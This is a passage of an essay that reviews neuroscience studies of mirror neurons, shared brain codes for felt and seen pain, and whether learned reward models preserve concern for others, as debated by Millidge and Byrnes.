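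The evidence from the wider literature is weaker. A meta-analysis of 52 studies, with 1,044 healthy participants, found that mirror activity correlated moderately with both sharing and understanding other people's feelings. The results were mixed and varied with whether researchers measured mirror activity by fMRI, EEG or magnetic stimulation. The few studies of motor empathy, such as mimicking expressions, found no significant relationship, although this is the kind of empathy closest to what mirror neurons do.

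A correlation of about 0.3 is moderate by convention and means that the two measures share about 9 per cent of their variation (0.3 squared). The average study had only about 20 participants, so few that chance could produce large correlations or hide real ones.

Most of these studies measured empathy with questionnaires. A common one has 28 statements, seven of them about concern for others, and asks people how well each describes them. Someone who likes to think of himself as kind may score highly and still walk past a child in pain. A correlation also doesn't show which causes which, because people who care about others may watch them more closely.

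Guidali, Franca and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Dimensions Influence Motor Resonance Magnitude*, tried to improve on this by combining data from 160 people in their own earlier experiments. They used magnetic pulses to make a hand muscle twitch while people watched a hand, and calculated:

motor resonance = (twitch while watching movement ÷ twitch while watching a still hand) − 1

A twitch that grew from 1.0 to 1.2 millivolts would get a resonance score of 0.2. Empathy scores didn't predict resonance when people watched a single finger move without a purpose. When they watched a hand grasp a bottle, resonance was stronger in those who said they often took other people's perspectives. When they watched a hand grasp another hand, it was stronger in those who reported more concern for others. The team hadn't registered its analysis in advance. An earlier experiment by the same group had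 already linked concern to grasping directed at another person.

### The trouble with mu suppression

Many of the EEG studies measure the mu rhythm, a wave of roughly 8 to 13 cycles per second over the brain areas that handle movement and touch. When a person sits still, many cells in these areas fire in sync and the rhythm is strong. When the person moves, the cells fire less in sync and the rhythm weakens, which is called mu suppression. It also weakens when people watch others move. In the 1950s, French researchers saw the rhythm vanish as seated volunteers watched a film of a boxing match, and in many of them it came back when the camera turned to the crowd.

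After the discovery of mirror neurons, researchers began to treat mu suppression as a sign of mirror activity. Hobson and Bishop (2017), in *The interpretation of mu suppression as an index of mirror neuron activity*, explain that this is unsafe because the alpha rhythm, which is strongest at the back of the head, has the same frequencies as mu and weakens when people pay attention. If a suffering face holds someone's attention better than a neutral one, alpha will weaken, and researchers may mistake the change for mu suppression when electrodes further forward pick it up. In one study, counting silently or watching objects move suppressed the supposed mu rhythm about as much as watching people did. In another, opening the eyes had a larger effect than any experimental condition.

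Mu studies also have statistical problems. Samples have usually been 20 or fewer, but Hobson and Bishop calculate that a typical design needs about 40 to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Researchers also differ on which frequencies count as mu, so they can choose the band that gives the best result. An analysis with three factors tests seven possible effects. If none is real, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 per cent, and with four factors it is about 54 per cent.

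Mu suppression tends to correlate with fMRI activity in mirror areas, but it also correlates with activity outside them. When researchers measured mu suppression and motor resonance in the same people, the two didn't correlate, although both are supposed to measure the mirror system.

### Recordings from single neurons

Scanners and scalp electrodes can't show whether the same neurons respond to performing an action and to seeing it, because a brain area might contain separate cells for each. Direct evidence in humans comes from electrodes inside the brain, and there is little of it. By 2022 only one study had recorded single neurons while people both performed and watched grasps and facial expressions. The researchers studied neurosurgical patients and found cells with mirror properties in several very different regions.

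Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions*, recorded neural activity through implants in the motor and parietal cortex of two people with paralysis in all four limbs. The participants either tried to lift, slide or rotate something with one hand or watched a video of the same action. In one participant's motor cortex, 63 of the recorded units (single neurons or small clusters) responded only when the participant tried to move, 20 only when the participant watched, and 7 in both cases. In the same person's parietal cortex, 76 units responded in both cases.

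In a further experiment, a single participant had to intend one action while watching another. The participant's parietal cortex represented the watched action only when it mattered for the task. If feelings work the same way, which nobody has shown, a brain with a shared code for pain might not use it for a stranger whose pain is irrelevant to its current task.

Newer monkey recordings also fit a modest view of mirror neurons. Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions*, recorded 433 premotor neurons, of which 285 were active during both performing and watching actions. Of the 240 with enough data, only 67 (28 per cent) showed a consistent ranking of the four grips across the two conditions. As a group, however, the mirror neurons carried partly the same information in both conditions, and their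 activity closely followed finger position and speed and how wide the hand had opened. Neurons that fired only when the monkey itself moved tracked its hand in much the same way.

Millidge's premise that brains reuse codes for self and other is therefore well supported for movement, though the reuse is partial and depends on context.

### A match without a motive

His conclusion does not follow from the premise alone. In the toy reward model V = a·p + b·s, a mirror neuron for grasping could at most supply a feature like p, meaning "someone is grasping". The weight a, which has to come from a reward, would determine whether the observer was glad, sorry or indifferent about the grasp.

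Mirroring can accompany hostility as well as kindness. In 2023 a team at Stanford University reported neurons in mice that fired both when a mouse was aggressive and when it watched others fight. Nautilus quotes a neurologist who called this the first example of mirror neurons for a complex social behaviour. Hickok would not call them mirror neurons, because the term was originally defined to mean motor cells.

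To test whether mirroring motivates people to help, experiments would have to change the mirroring and measure what people then give up for someone else. Bonini and colleagues cite one study of roughly this kind, which found that activity in the touch areas of an observer's brain can contribute causally to decisions to help. This finding is more relevant to concern than correlations with questionnaire scores. But the touch areas may contribute by helping the observer judge how badly someone is hurt, in which case something else would have to make the observer care.

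A shared code for one's own and others' pain would be more likely to produce concern for others than a shared code for grasping, because pain is already bad for whoever feels it. Researchers have found cells in the cingulate cortex of rats that respond to another rat's pain, and the human insula and cingulate cortex respond both to a person's own pain and to other people's.

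## Whether one's own pain and another's share a neural code

One experiment strongly influenced the idea that we feel other people's pain using the same brain systems as for our own. For *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004), Tania Singer and colleagues scanned volunteers whose romantic partners were in the same room. Sometimes the volunteer received a painful shock, and sometimes a signal indicated that her partner was getting a similar one. The anterior insula and the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex became active in both cases.

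Other areas responded only to the volunteer's own pain, including the back of the insula, a part of the cingulate further back, and the somatosensory cortex, which maps touch and pain onto parts of the body. Singer's team concluded that people share the unpleasantness of someone else's pain but not the sensation. Volunteers with higher empathy scores also had stronger responses in the insula and cingulate.

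Lamm, Decety and Singer (2011), in *Meta-analytic evidence for common and distinct neural networks*, pooled brain maps from nine studies and peak locations from 32, and again found overlap in the same two regions. They also explained why studies had disagreed about whether the somatosensory cortex responds to another person's pain. It responded when people saw pictures of a hand or foot being hurt, but not when an abstract cue indicated that someone was in pain. The cues produced more activity in areas used for mentalising than the pictures did. Fallon, Roberts and Stancak (2020), in *Shared and distinct functional networks for empathy and pain processing*, compared 39 studies of observed pain with 180 of felt pain and found both overlap and differences.

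Many researchers took the overlap as evidence for what Lamm (2019) calls the shared representations account, which holds that empathizing with an emotion uses neural processes that also underlie feeling it. Millidge and Byrnes both rely on something like this being true of pain. But two experiences can activate the same brain region without sharing a neural code.

### Why overlap in a region is not enough

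A scanner divides the brain into small boxes called voxels and measures one signal for each. A voxel about 3 millimetres across contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. Suppose a voxel contains two groups of neurons mixed together, A and B. Group A fires only when you are hurt, and group B fires only when you see someone else hurt. If each group adds 10 units to the signal, the scanner records 10 in both cases. A single group that fired in both cases would produce the same reading.

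Multivariate pattern analysis, which predicts a mental state from the fine pattern of activity across many voxels, can sometimes tell these possibilities apart. Suppose a neighbouring pair of voxels contains the two groups in different proportions:

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own pain (group A fires) | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Another's pain (group B fires) | 2 | 8 | 5 |

The two rows have the same average but opposite patterns. If the same cells fired in both cases, the rows would match. But the method can't distinguish two separate codes from a shared one if every voxel contains the groups in equal proportions, because both rows would then be 5 and 5.

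The other difficulty is that the insula and cingulate respond to many things besides pain. Across more than 3,500 imaging studies of all kinds of tasks, they were among the regions most often found active. Parts of the cingulate that respond to pain can even become active in people born unable to feel it. So activity in these regions doesn't show that someone is in pain, let alone sharing another person's pain.

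The regions may not be necessary for suffering, either. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient whose encephalitis had destroyed much of the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides. After putting a hand in painfully cold water, the patient still grimaced, pulled away and reported that it was unpleasant, as people without the damage do. This is only one patient, and other areas may have taken over after the illness. But the case is a reason not to assume that the insula and cingulate are what make pain unpleasant.

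### Krishnan's two patterns

Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, looked for the brain pattern that best tracked each kind of pain, to compare the two. In one session, 28 people felt heat of 46, 47 or 48°C on the left forearm or foot for 11 seconds each time. In another, on a different day, they looked at pictures of injuries to hands and feet, also for 11 seconds each, and imagined the injuries happening to themselves. After each trial they rated how much pain they felt or would feel. Average ratings in the two sessions were about the same.

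For felt pain, the team used a pattern from earlier research called the Neurologic Pain Signature. It gives each voxel a weight, w, and combines the weights with the activity, v, in those voxels:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

If the pattern tracks pain, a person's score should be higher for strong heat than for mild heat. The team then trained a new pattern to predict people's ratings of the pictures. They tested it on each participant using a version trained only on the others.

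| | Strong heat scored above mild heat | Severe injuries scored above mild ones |
|---|---|---|
| Felt-pain pattern | 28 of 28 people (100%) | 9 of 28 (32%) |
| Seen-pain pattern | 18 of 28 (64%) | 28 of 28 (100%) |

Guessing would get about 14 of 28 right, and neither 9 nor 18 is far enough from 14 to rule out chance. Each pattern worked perfectly on its own kind of pain, but the team found no reliable sign that it worked on the other.

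The weights were also almost unrelated across the whole brain, with a correlation of −0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was −0.31 inside the anterior insula and −0.41 inside the cingulate, so voxels that counted towards pain in one pattern tended to count against it in the other. When the team trained separate patterns for each person within these two regions, the correlations were close to zero, and patterns for one kind of pain again failed to predict the other.

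The felt-pain pattern relied on the insula, cingulate and somatosensory areas, while the seen-pain pattern relied on the amygdala and areas used for mentalising. Krishnan and colleagues could also tell from brain activity whether the pain was in an arm or a leg, with 93 per cent accuracy for both felt and seen pain. But for seen pain, the information about which limb was hurt wasn't in the parts of the somatosensory cortex that map one's own arm and leg. They concluded that people understand another's pain mostly by representing that person's state of mind, and suggested that this is why people so easily give too little weight to others' suffering.

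### Heat on the skin, injuries on a screen

The comparison is confounded because people felt the heat but saw the injuries, so some of the difference between the patterns must come from the use of different senses. The felt-pain score even fell below zero while people looked at the pictures, partly because looking at them activated visual areas where activity lowers the score.

The team addressed some of this by retraining the seen-pain pattern without the visual cortex. It still ranked the injuries correctly in 93 per cent of people and still failed on heat. Because the heat was on the left side of the body and the pictured injuries were on the right, they also tried a mirror image of the pattern, with similar results. The most useful safeguard is that severe and mild injuries were both shown as pictures, so looking at a picture can't explain why the felt-pain score was no higher for the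 severe ones.

A more awkward problem is that participants imagined the injuries happening to themselves, so nobody had to think about another person's pain. Krishnan and colleagues chose this instruction because earlier work suggested it would increase the overlap. If picturing your own crushed finger doesn't engage the code for felt pain, picturing a stranger's seems even less likely to. But imagining and rating a pain is deliberate, which might explain the activity in mentalising areas, and someone who just sees an accident may react differently. In a smaller test, 15 people received shocks and watched others' pain without imagining it as their own. The felt-pain pattern responded more to the shocks in all 15, but this shows only that the pattern distinguishes getting a shock from looking at a picture.

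The choice of the felt-pain pattern may also have affected the result. Researchers value the Neurologic Pain Signature because it responds much less to things that resemble pain, such as anticipating it, remembering it or being rejected, so it will leave out much of what felt pain shares with anything else. The team got similar results with a new pattern trained on their own heat data, which is reassuring, but they acknowledge that their approach wasn't designed to be as sensitive as possible to shared codes. A pattern has to work in about 20 of the 28 people before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so they could easily have missed a weak common signal.

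### A shared code for unpleasantness

Other teams have found such a signal, including in an earlier pattern analysis of 28 women, *Felt and seen pain evoke the same local patterns of cortical activity* (2011). But similar patterns might mean only that both experiences are unpleasant.

Corradi-Dell'Acqua, Tusche and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-modal representations of first-hand and vicarious pain, disgust and fairness*, tested this by studying disgust and unfair treatment as well as pain. Nineteen women received painful shocks and disgusting tastes, matched for unpleasantness, and watched a friend receive the same. They also played a game in which strangers made unfair offers of money to them or the friend. The team trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort brain patterns into categories, to recognise one kind of event and then tested it on another.

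In the left anterior insula and the middle part of the cingulate, a classifier trained to recognise a woman's own pain from electric shocks could also detect her friend's pain. But it also detected unfair offers and her own or her friend's disgust at foul tastes, so the shared code isn't specific to pain. It might represent unpleasantness, or perhaps arousal, since the study included no pleasant but exciting events that could separate the two. In the right anterior insula, classifiers could recognise the kind of event they had trained on, but mostly failed on the others.

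The shared signal was also weak. The team measured accuracy with d′, which is 0 for guessing. The score between a woman's own pain and her friend's was at least 0.21 in both regions. An unbiased classifier at 0.21 would be right about 54 per cent of the time. Such a result can be statistically reliable across a group even if nearly all the detail is in separate codes. However, scanner noise also makes any real overlap look smaller than it is.

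*Is Empathy for Pain Unique in Its Neural Correlates?*, a meta-analysis, found that empathy for pain and empathy for other bad states involved many of the same regions, but that average activity in parts of the insula and cingulate was higher for pain. No region responded more to the other states. Those parts of the insula and cingulate may contain something specific to pain, or a picture of a knife going into a finger may just provoke a stronger reaction than a picture of someone looking sad.

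### A larger study that found pain

The best evidence for a shared code specific to pain comes from Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*. They scanned 238 young adults, far more than in the other pattern studies, who simply looked at pictures. Some pictures showed hands and feet in painful situations, such as a knife cutting a hand, and others showed faces in pain. The comparison pictures showed harmless scenes, such as a knife cutting vegetables, or neutral faces.

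Zhou and colleagues trained one pattern to separate both kinds of painful picture from the harmless ones, which it did with 91 per cent accuracy. They then applied it to scans of 33 other people who had felt heat on the forearm. Although the pattern was trained only on pictures, it ranked high pain above low pain in 94 per cent of these people. It separated unpleasant but painless pictures from neutral ones with only 59 per cent accuracy.

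In the reverse test, a pattern trained to recognise unpleasant, painless pictures did so with 86 per cent accuracy, but its score wasn't reliably related to how much the heat hurt. So general unpleasantness doesn't easily explain why the pattern for seen pain worked on heat. However, the pattern for unpleasant pictures could pick out pictures of injured limbs 70 per cent of the time, so the two patterns weren't completely separate.

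Much of the common signal was in the middle of the insula. Using that area alone, Zhou and colleagues could still rank high heat pain above low in 88 per cent of people. The location makes sense, because the mid-insula receives pain signals from the body, and stimulating it electrically can cause pain. Stimulating the anterior insula, the area featured in the best-known findings on shared pain, doesn't appear to cause pain.

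This result is hard to reconcile with Krishnan's, although Tor Wager is an author of both studies. The correlation between the two teams' seen-pain patterns was only 0.04, so the patterns measured different things. To explain the difference, Zhou and colleagues point to their larger sample and to the instructions, since their participants only looked while Krishnan's imagined and rated.

The teams also trained their patterns on different tasks. Krishnan's pattern had to predict how much an injury would hurt, and nearly all the information for that might come from thinking about the injury. Zhou's had to detect whether there was an injury at all, which could also involve alarm or a sense of danger to the body. The unpleasant pictures only partly control for this, because they varied much more than the injuries did. What Zhou's pattern shares with felt heat could therefore be pain or something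 like "a body is being damaged". Either would be closer to what Millidge needs than the general unpleasantness in the left anterior insula.

### Changing one's own pain

Pattern studies show a resemblance between neural responses to one's own pain and to another's, but a more direct test is to reduce people's own pain and see whether their response to other people's pain also falls. Markus Rütgen and colleagues did this with placebos, sham treatments that people believe are painkillers. As Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge, a placebo for one's own pain can also reduce the pain people feel for someone else. Drugs that block the brain's opioid receptors, which help to control pain, also affect neural responses to both kinds of pain.

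This result would be surprising if felt and seen pain had nothing in common, but it has other possible explanations. Opioids act in much of the brain and affect mood as well as pain. Someone who thinks she has taken a painkiller may also judge a shock by how it would feel to her at that moment, and so rate everyone's pain lower. The placebo would then affect her estimate of the other person's pain without her sharing that pain.

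In *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, researchers used hypnotic suggestion to reduce the pain people felt in one hand. When these people then saw pictures of other people's hands in pain, their anterior insula, thalamus and amygdala responded less than usual. Their responses to other attention-grabbing pictures didn't fall, so hypnosis hadn't just made them calmer in general.

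The evidence is less consistent on whether people share the physical sensation. *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found that a placebo reduced activity in the posterior insula, a sensory area, when people looked at pictures of others in pain. But the participants had been selected because they responded well to placebos. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* tested whether seeing someone's injured right hand engages the observer's own sensory map of the right hand. The placebo did not reduce empathy in the way expected if that map were involved.

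People born unable to feel pain provide a natural version of the same experiment, since they resemble Byrnes's Nadia with her pain signal fixed at zero. According to research cited in *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (Li, Racey and colleagues, 2025), they greatly underestimate other people's pain when there are no emotional cues, such as a cry or a grimace. Having felt pain therefore seems to help people recognise it in others. But the difficulty depends on the lack of cues, which suggests that people can also learn to recognise a kind of suffering they have never felt. People born without pain have still been frightened, sad and sick, so their case doesn't test whether a mind with no bad states at all could do the same.

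### Recordings from inside the insula

A scanner's reading can rise because a region is receiving signals from elsewhere, even if its own neurons aren't firing more. Soyman, Bruls and colleagues (2022), in *Intracranial human recordings reveal association between neural activity and perceived intensity*, avoided this problem by recording from seven people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the insula for medical reasons. The patients watched two-second films of a woman in pain and rated how much pain she felt. In some films a belt slapped her hand, and in others only her face was visible as she received a shock.

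At 27 of 85 recording sites, fast electrical activity increased with the pain the patient saw. About four sites would be expected to show this by chance. The activity rose only when the pain seemed at least moderate. It followed the belt's motion when the belt came down on the hand but not when it was being lifted, so it wasn't just a response to movement.

In three of the patients, finer wires picked up 28 probable single neurons. Eight of them fired more as the pain looked worse. Two did so for both hands and faces, three only for hands and three only for faces. The insula therefore seems to contain cells that respond to particular signs of pain and a few that respond to pain however it shows.

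Soyman and colleagues describe this as arguably the first evidence that neurons in the insula itself represent how much someone else is suffering. They don't claim that the cells are specific to pain, since the films showed no other emotions. They also didn't hurt the patients, so nobody knows whether the same cells would have fired if the belt had hit the patient's own hand. Identifying a mirror neuron for pain would require that test.

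There is a little evidence of that kind for the cingulate. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* describes recordings from human neurons that were active both when a patient felt pain and when the patient saw it in someone else, but Soyman and colleagues count only one neuron in that earlier work that responded to the sight of a finger being pricked. The cingulate cells in rats are better evidence because they respond to both the animal's own pain and another rat's, and they fire more as the other rat's pain gets worse.

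### People who feel the pain they see

Some people report feeling pain when they see another person hurt. If they see someone trap a finger in a drawer, they may feel pain in the same finger or a more general pain that is hard to place. Li and colleagues call these people vicarious pain responders and estimate that they make up as much as a quarter of the population. The researchers suspected that shared codes exist mainly in these responders, and that studies such as Krishnan's had missed the codes by averaging responders with everyone else.

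The researchers screened about 500 students with videos of injections and sports injuries, and recruited 40 responders and 25 non-responders. Their design also avoided comparing heat with pictures. The participant and the experimenter both wore electrodes, and an arrow showed who would get the next shock. One lightning bolt meant no shock, two meant a low one, and three meant a high one. The experimenter never received any shocks, but most participants tended to believe that she did.

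Before scanning, non-responders rated their own shocks as worse than the experimenter's, even when the cues were the same. Among responders, this gap was smaller or reversed. In the scanner, average activity didn't differ between the groups. Li and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell whether the participant or the experimenter was the target on each trial. These were less accurate for responders, and group membership accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in accuracy. The classifiers still did better than chance, so responders' brains did distinguish self from other, but less sharply than non-responders' brains.

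A blurrier boundary doesn't necessarily mean that one's own pain and another's share a neural code. Classifiers trained to tell whether the experimenter was getting a shock performed at chance in every region, so the team couldn't directly detect a response to the other person's pain in these areas. Oddly, the same classifiers did better than chance when tested on the participant's own pain. One possible reason is that a person's own pain produces a strong signal that even a poor classifier can sometimes detect. Another is that the lightning bolts warning of a shock looked the same whoever the target was, so the classifiers may have picked up a response to the warning rather than to pain.

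In the left somatosensory cortex, classifiers trained on the experimenter's pain predicted the participant's own pain better in responders than in non-responders, which suggests that responders shared more of the sensation itself. But Li and colleagues checked eight areas for such a difference and found it only there. Across eight independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one such result about 34 per cent of the time.

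The groups may also have differed in where they directed their attention. Afterwards, non-responders said they had tended to think about themselves while the experimenter was getting a shock, whereas responders had thought more about her. Paying more attention to her could have made her pain more vivid to responders even if both groups' brains encode pain in the same way.

It's also hard to say how many responders there are, because the count depends on what people are asked. Zhou and colleagues asked a separate group of 38 people how much pain they experienced when looking at pictures of injured limbs. The average was 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 1.5 for the harmless pictures. Based on Li's figures, about three-quarters of people should have reported no pain, so some of Zhou's raters were probably describing discomfort, or how much they thought the injury would hurt.

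### How much is shared, and whether it is pain

The evidence supports a partial overlap. Most of what your brain represents about the pain of your own burnt hand, including its location and intensity, seems to be missing or coded differently when you see someone else's. The most reliable shared element, in the left anterior insula and the cingulate, seems to be unpleasantness or arousal. Zhou's results make it fairly likely that the mid-insula also carries a shared signal more specific to pain or injury, in ordinary people as well as responders. Responders probably have more overlap than others, but the only evidence so far is one study with modest effects.

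A shared code for unpleasantness gives Millidge only limited support. His argument needs a shared concept of pain, and unpleasantness is much closer to the value, V, that the reward model attaches to that concept. If own and others' pain have mainly unpleasantness in common, the scans are evidence that people dislike seeing others hurt, which was already known, but not of how that dislike arose. It could have spilled over from one's own pain, as Millidge thinks, or come from an inborn circuit, as Byrnes thinks. The mid-insula signal is better evidence for Millidge's premise because it seems to come closer to the concept of pain itself.

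Byrnes's theory requires less overlap. Another person's pain only has to activate Nadia's concept of pain for a fraction of a second, long enough for a short-term predictor to respond. Krishnan's pictures stayed on the screen for 11 seconds, and averaging over that time could easily have hidden a brief response at the start. Krishnan's result therefore doesn't refute the theory, but most scanning studies can't test it either. Electrodes are fast enough to detect such a response, but researchers would need to record from the same cells while a patient feels mild pain and while the patient sees someone else feel it. Almost nobody has done this in humans.

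## Whether learning removes concern that spills over from the self

A brain that uses the same code for its own pain and other people's may at first dislike both. In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes objects to Millidge's theory, arguing that the dislike of other people's pain would soon fade as the brain learned that their pain doesn't hurt the observer.

### Tofu and feta

Tofu and feta look alike and you can pick up both with a fork, so the brain's codes for them presumably overlap. But an adult's liking for tofu doesn't make him like feta, because he has tried both and has a separate opinion of each. Byrnes compares this with eating tofu himself and watching his friend Ahmed eat it. These situations also have a lot in common, but Byrnes chews and gets full only when he eats the tofu himself.

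A world model that confused the self with other people would make very poor predictions, so it must represent them differently somewhere, and the reward model can learn from that difference. When another person's lunch, say Ahmed's, leads the reward model to predict a reward, that reward doesn't arrive, and the prediction error lowers the value the model assigns to Ahmed's lunch.

Byrnes expects some spillover at first. A child who loves tofu may like the look of feta until she tastes it or someone tells her it's a different food. A baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. But he thinks the effect on motives "doesn't even last five minutes". The overlap in meaning does last, because "tofu" means the same thing whoever eats it.

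One commenter argued that if you work out how someone feels by imagining yourself in their situation, imagining an unpleasant situation will itself be unpleasant. Byrnes replied that brains keep track of why something is good or bad. If you enjoy the feel of a fork sliding into tofu, you can expect to enjoy it with feta, but if you only like the taste of tofu, you have no reason to expect that. Similarly, a sociopath who sees someone get punched may remember being punched himself, notice that nothing hurts this time, and be unaffected. Byrnes added that people have endured torture out of empathy, which a passing unpleasant thought could hardly explain.

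### The same argument in numbers

Suppose a learned reward model values situations as

V = a·x + b·s

Here x is 1 if someone is fed, and s is 1 if the one fed is the agent. The agent gets a reward of 1 from each of its own meals and 0 from anyone else's. Both weights start at zero, and each prediction error changes the weights of the features that are present.

At first the agent learns only from its own meals. Both features are always present, so the weights grow together until they add up to 1, at a = b = 0.5. So when the agent first sees someone else eat, it values that meal at 0.5.

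Suppose the agent now watches as many meals as it eats. The first meal it watches produces an error of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which lowers a, and its own meals then raise b to make up the difference. The weights end at a = 0 and b = 1, so the agent no longer cares whether anyone else eats. If each error shifts the weights by a tenth of its size, the value of another's meal falls to about 0.05 after 50 meals of each kind. A child who ate three meals a day with one other person would reach 50 of each in about 17 days.

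Engineers often penalise large weights so that a model doesn't read too much into limited data, which is a form of regularisation. With one meal of each kind, the agent might minimise half the summed squared errors plus a small penalty:

½[(1 − a − b)² + a²] + 0.05(a² + b²)

The minimum is at a ≈ 0.076 and b ≈ 0.84, so a little spillover remains. But with ten meals of each kind, the errors outweigh the penalty and a falls to about 0.01.

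Switching off learning while the agent attends to others, as in Byrnes's theory of gated learning, has a much larger effect. The agent then never corrects its weights in response to other people's meals.

| What the agent learns from | a | b | Value of another's meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own meals only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Its own and others' meals equally | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, with a penalty on large weights | 0.076 | 0.84 | 0.076 |
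| The same, with learning off while it attends to others | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### Three ways the value might survive

The reward model might be too simple to make the correction. Suppose the agent also learns from times when it goes unfed, which give it no reward. It now has to learn that only the combination of "fed" and "me" is good, and a model that can only add its features can't represent that. The best fit is a = b = ⅓, so a third of the value spills over however long the agent learns. The agent also undervalues its own meals, and one extra feature that multiplies x by s would fix both problems. Brains already make harder distinctions, such as telling an insult from a joke, so they can surely represent this combination.

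Millidge's point that separate codes for self and others are inefficient does little to show that concern would survive learning here, because the agent in the example keeps one concept of "fed" for everybody and still stops caring about others.

A better reply is that other people's welfare often does affect one's own. If someone else's meal usually means leftovers worth 0.5, then a = b = 0.5 is correct and learning has no error to remove. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that in a very social species whose young can't look after themselves, this might be enough to make kindness rewarding without a special circuit.

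Byrnes accepts that depending on other people's welfare would make people act kindly, but he expects people who are kind for this reason to betray others as soon as circumstances change. He compares this to driving, which he avoided as a child because it was illegal and dangerous, and started without a second thought when he was old enough. Teenagers are notorious for not caring about their parents' welfare, even while they still depend on it.

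Matthew Barnett, another participant in the discussion, thinks the habit can outlast the incentive because people learn that hurting others rarely pays off and come to hold this as a moral principle. Byrnes replied that using a bookmark is also usually a good idea, but nobody thinks it's wicked not to. He attributes people's strong feelings about moral rules to the inborn drive for admiration. Barnett agreed that only some useful habits become moral ones, and suggested that the difference depends on which ones people learn to see in moral terms. That is plausible, but it leaves open why moral teaching affects people so strongly, which Byrnes tries to explain with the drive for admiration.

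### What Byrnes and Millidge said to each other

Byrnes raised this problem in 2023, in the comments on *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, with the example of eating chocolate. If the brainstem rewards me only when I eat chocolate, my reward model should soon stop predicting a reward when you eat it. But adults have empathy, so something must prevent this correction.

He offered three possibilities. The first was that the reward model might not distinguish the agent's own experiences from other people's, which he thought would be hard to arrange. In the example above, an agent with such a model would value every meal at 0.5 and enjoy watching someone else eat lunch as much as eating it. The second was regularisation, though he didn't know how it would work. He preferred the third, that the brain detects when a thought is about someone else's feelings and withholds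 the error signal, but he didn't yet know how it could do this.

Millidge replied that the correction "actually happens a lot". He thinks people lose empathy with age and experience, and that repeated exposure dulls their response to other people's joys and sufferings. He suggested that where empathy lasts, the brain passes the signal to another region, which checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then delivers a real reward or penalty. In the toy model, a real reward of 0.5 for a friend's meal would keep *a* at 0.5, just as leftovers would.

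Byrnes asked how that region would tell friends from enemies, and later called Millidge's answer "a bit vague". His own compassion/spite circuit has since supplied much of the missing detail. Both men therefore accept that the codes for self and other overlap, and both add something to the learned reward model to explain why concern lasts. They still disagree mostly about what to call the default. On either account, an engineer who left out the extra mechanism should expect the machine's concern to fade. Millidge hopes to build on that concern through further training, which would then have to start before it faded.

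Byrnes and Millidge also disagree about why empathetic reactions fade with repetition. Byrnes says he still cringes when he sees somebody get punched in the stomach, but might stop if he saw it every day. He thinks this would mostly be because he had learned to direct his attention elsewhere. Millidge thinks ordinary desensitisation is more likely. He argues that people who could control their empathy this way would seek out other people's pleasures, but empathetic reactions to those pleasures fade too.

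A cringe may also outlast concern because it takes so little effort. Byrnes points out that it's worth tensing up at every flash in the corner of your eye, even if only 2 per cent of them mean a blow to the stomach. Avoiding one serious injury justifies fifty needless cringes, so the brain should be slow to unlearn them. This reasoning doesn't apply to a motive that makes someone give up time or money for a stranger.

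### People who see pain every day

Doctors and nurses see a great deal of pain, and very little of it is their own. If learning from errors gradually removes concern for others, they should lose theirs fastest.

Experienced doctors seem to see a little less pain in other people. Gleichgerrcht and Decety (2014), in *The relationship between different facets of empathy, pain perception and compassion fatigue*, showed 1,199 doctors videos of people in pain. Doctors with more years of practice rated the pain lower than those with fewer, with a standardised difference of 0.16. If you picked one doctor from each group at random, the more experienced one would give the lower rating about 55 per cent of the time. The videos upset both groups about equally.

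That is a tiny change for doctors who had practised for almost 20 years on average, whereas the toy agent lost nine-tenths of its concern in less than three weeks. Byrnes could reply that any true spillover disappeared when the doctors were toddlers, and that their present concern comes from a source that experience doesn't correct. The result therefore fits his view, and Millidge's amended one, better than it fits spillover alone. But doctors also earn money and gratitude by relieving pain, so their patients' welfare does affect their own.

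Most studies of this kind compare different people at a single time, so they can't separate the effects of the job from differences in who stays in it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of factors associated with pain empathy among nursing professionals*, found that 23 of 27 studies had this design. Saito, Noguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Empathy and Coping Traits on Psychological Responses*, instead followed the same 118 medical and nursing students through their first year or so of paid work. On scales from 7 to 35, their average concern for others fell from 24.4 to 23.6 over two years, while their distress at others' suffering rose from 21.9 to 23.0. If learning simply erased the value of other people's pain, both should have fallen.

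Brain responses to others' pain change more than ratings of it do. In Dirupo, Totaro and colleagues' *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network* (2021), 26 senior medical students had weaker responses in the anterior insula and cingulate to expressions of pain than 26 people outside medicine did, although the two groups rated the pain about the same. *Empathy in Clinical Practice* describes an earlier comparison in which the sight of needles pricking hands and feet activated pain-related areas in people who weren't doctors, but areas involved in attention and self-control in doctors.

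This looks more like holding back a response than losing it, since a brain that had stopped responding would have nothing to control. But in a follow-up with EEG, according to *How Situational Context Impacts Empathic Responses and Brain Activation Patterns*, the same images produced both an early and a late response in other people and neither in doctors. So either doctors begin controlling the response within about a tenth of a second, or it never starts.

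*The Empathetic Involvement of Nurses in the Context of Neuroscience*, a study of 100 nurses, also suggests that the response remains. Nurses with longer service perceived less pain in hospital patients but more in patients at home. If a reward model had learned that other people's pain never matters, the response should be weaker in both settings.

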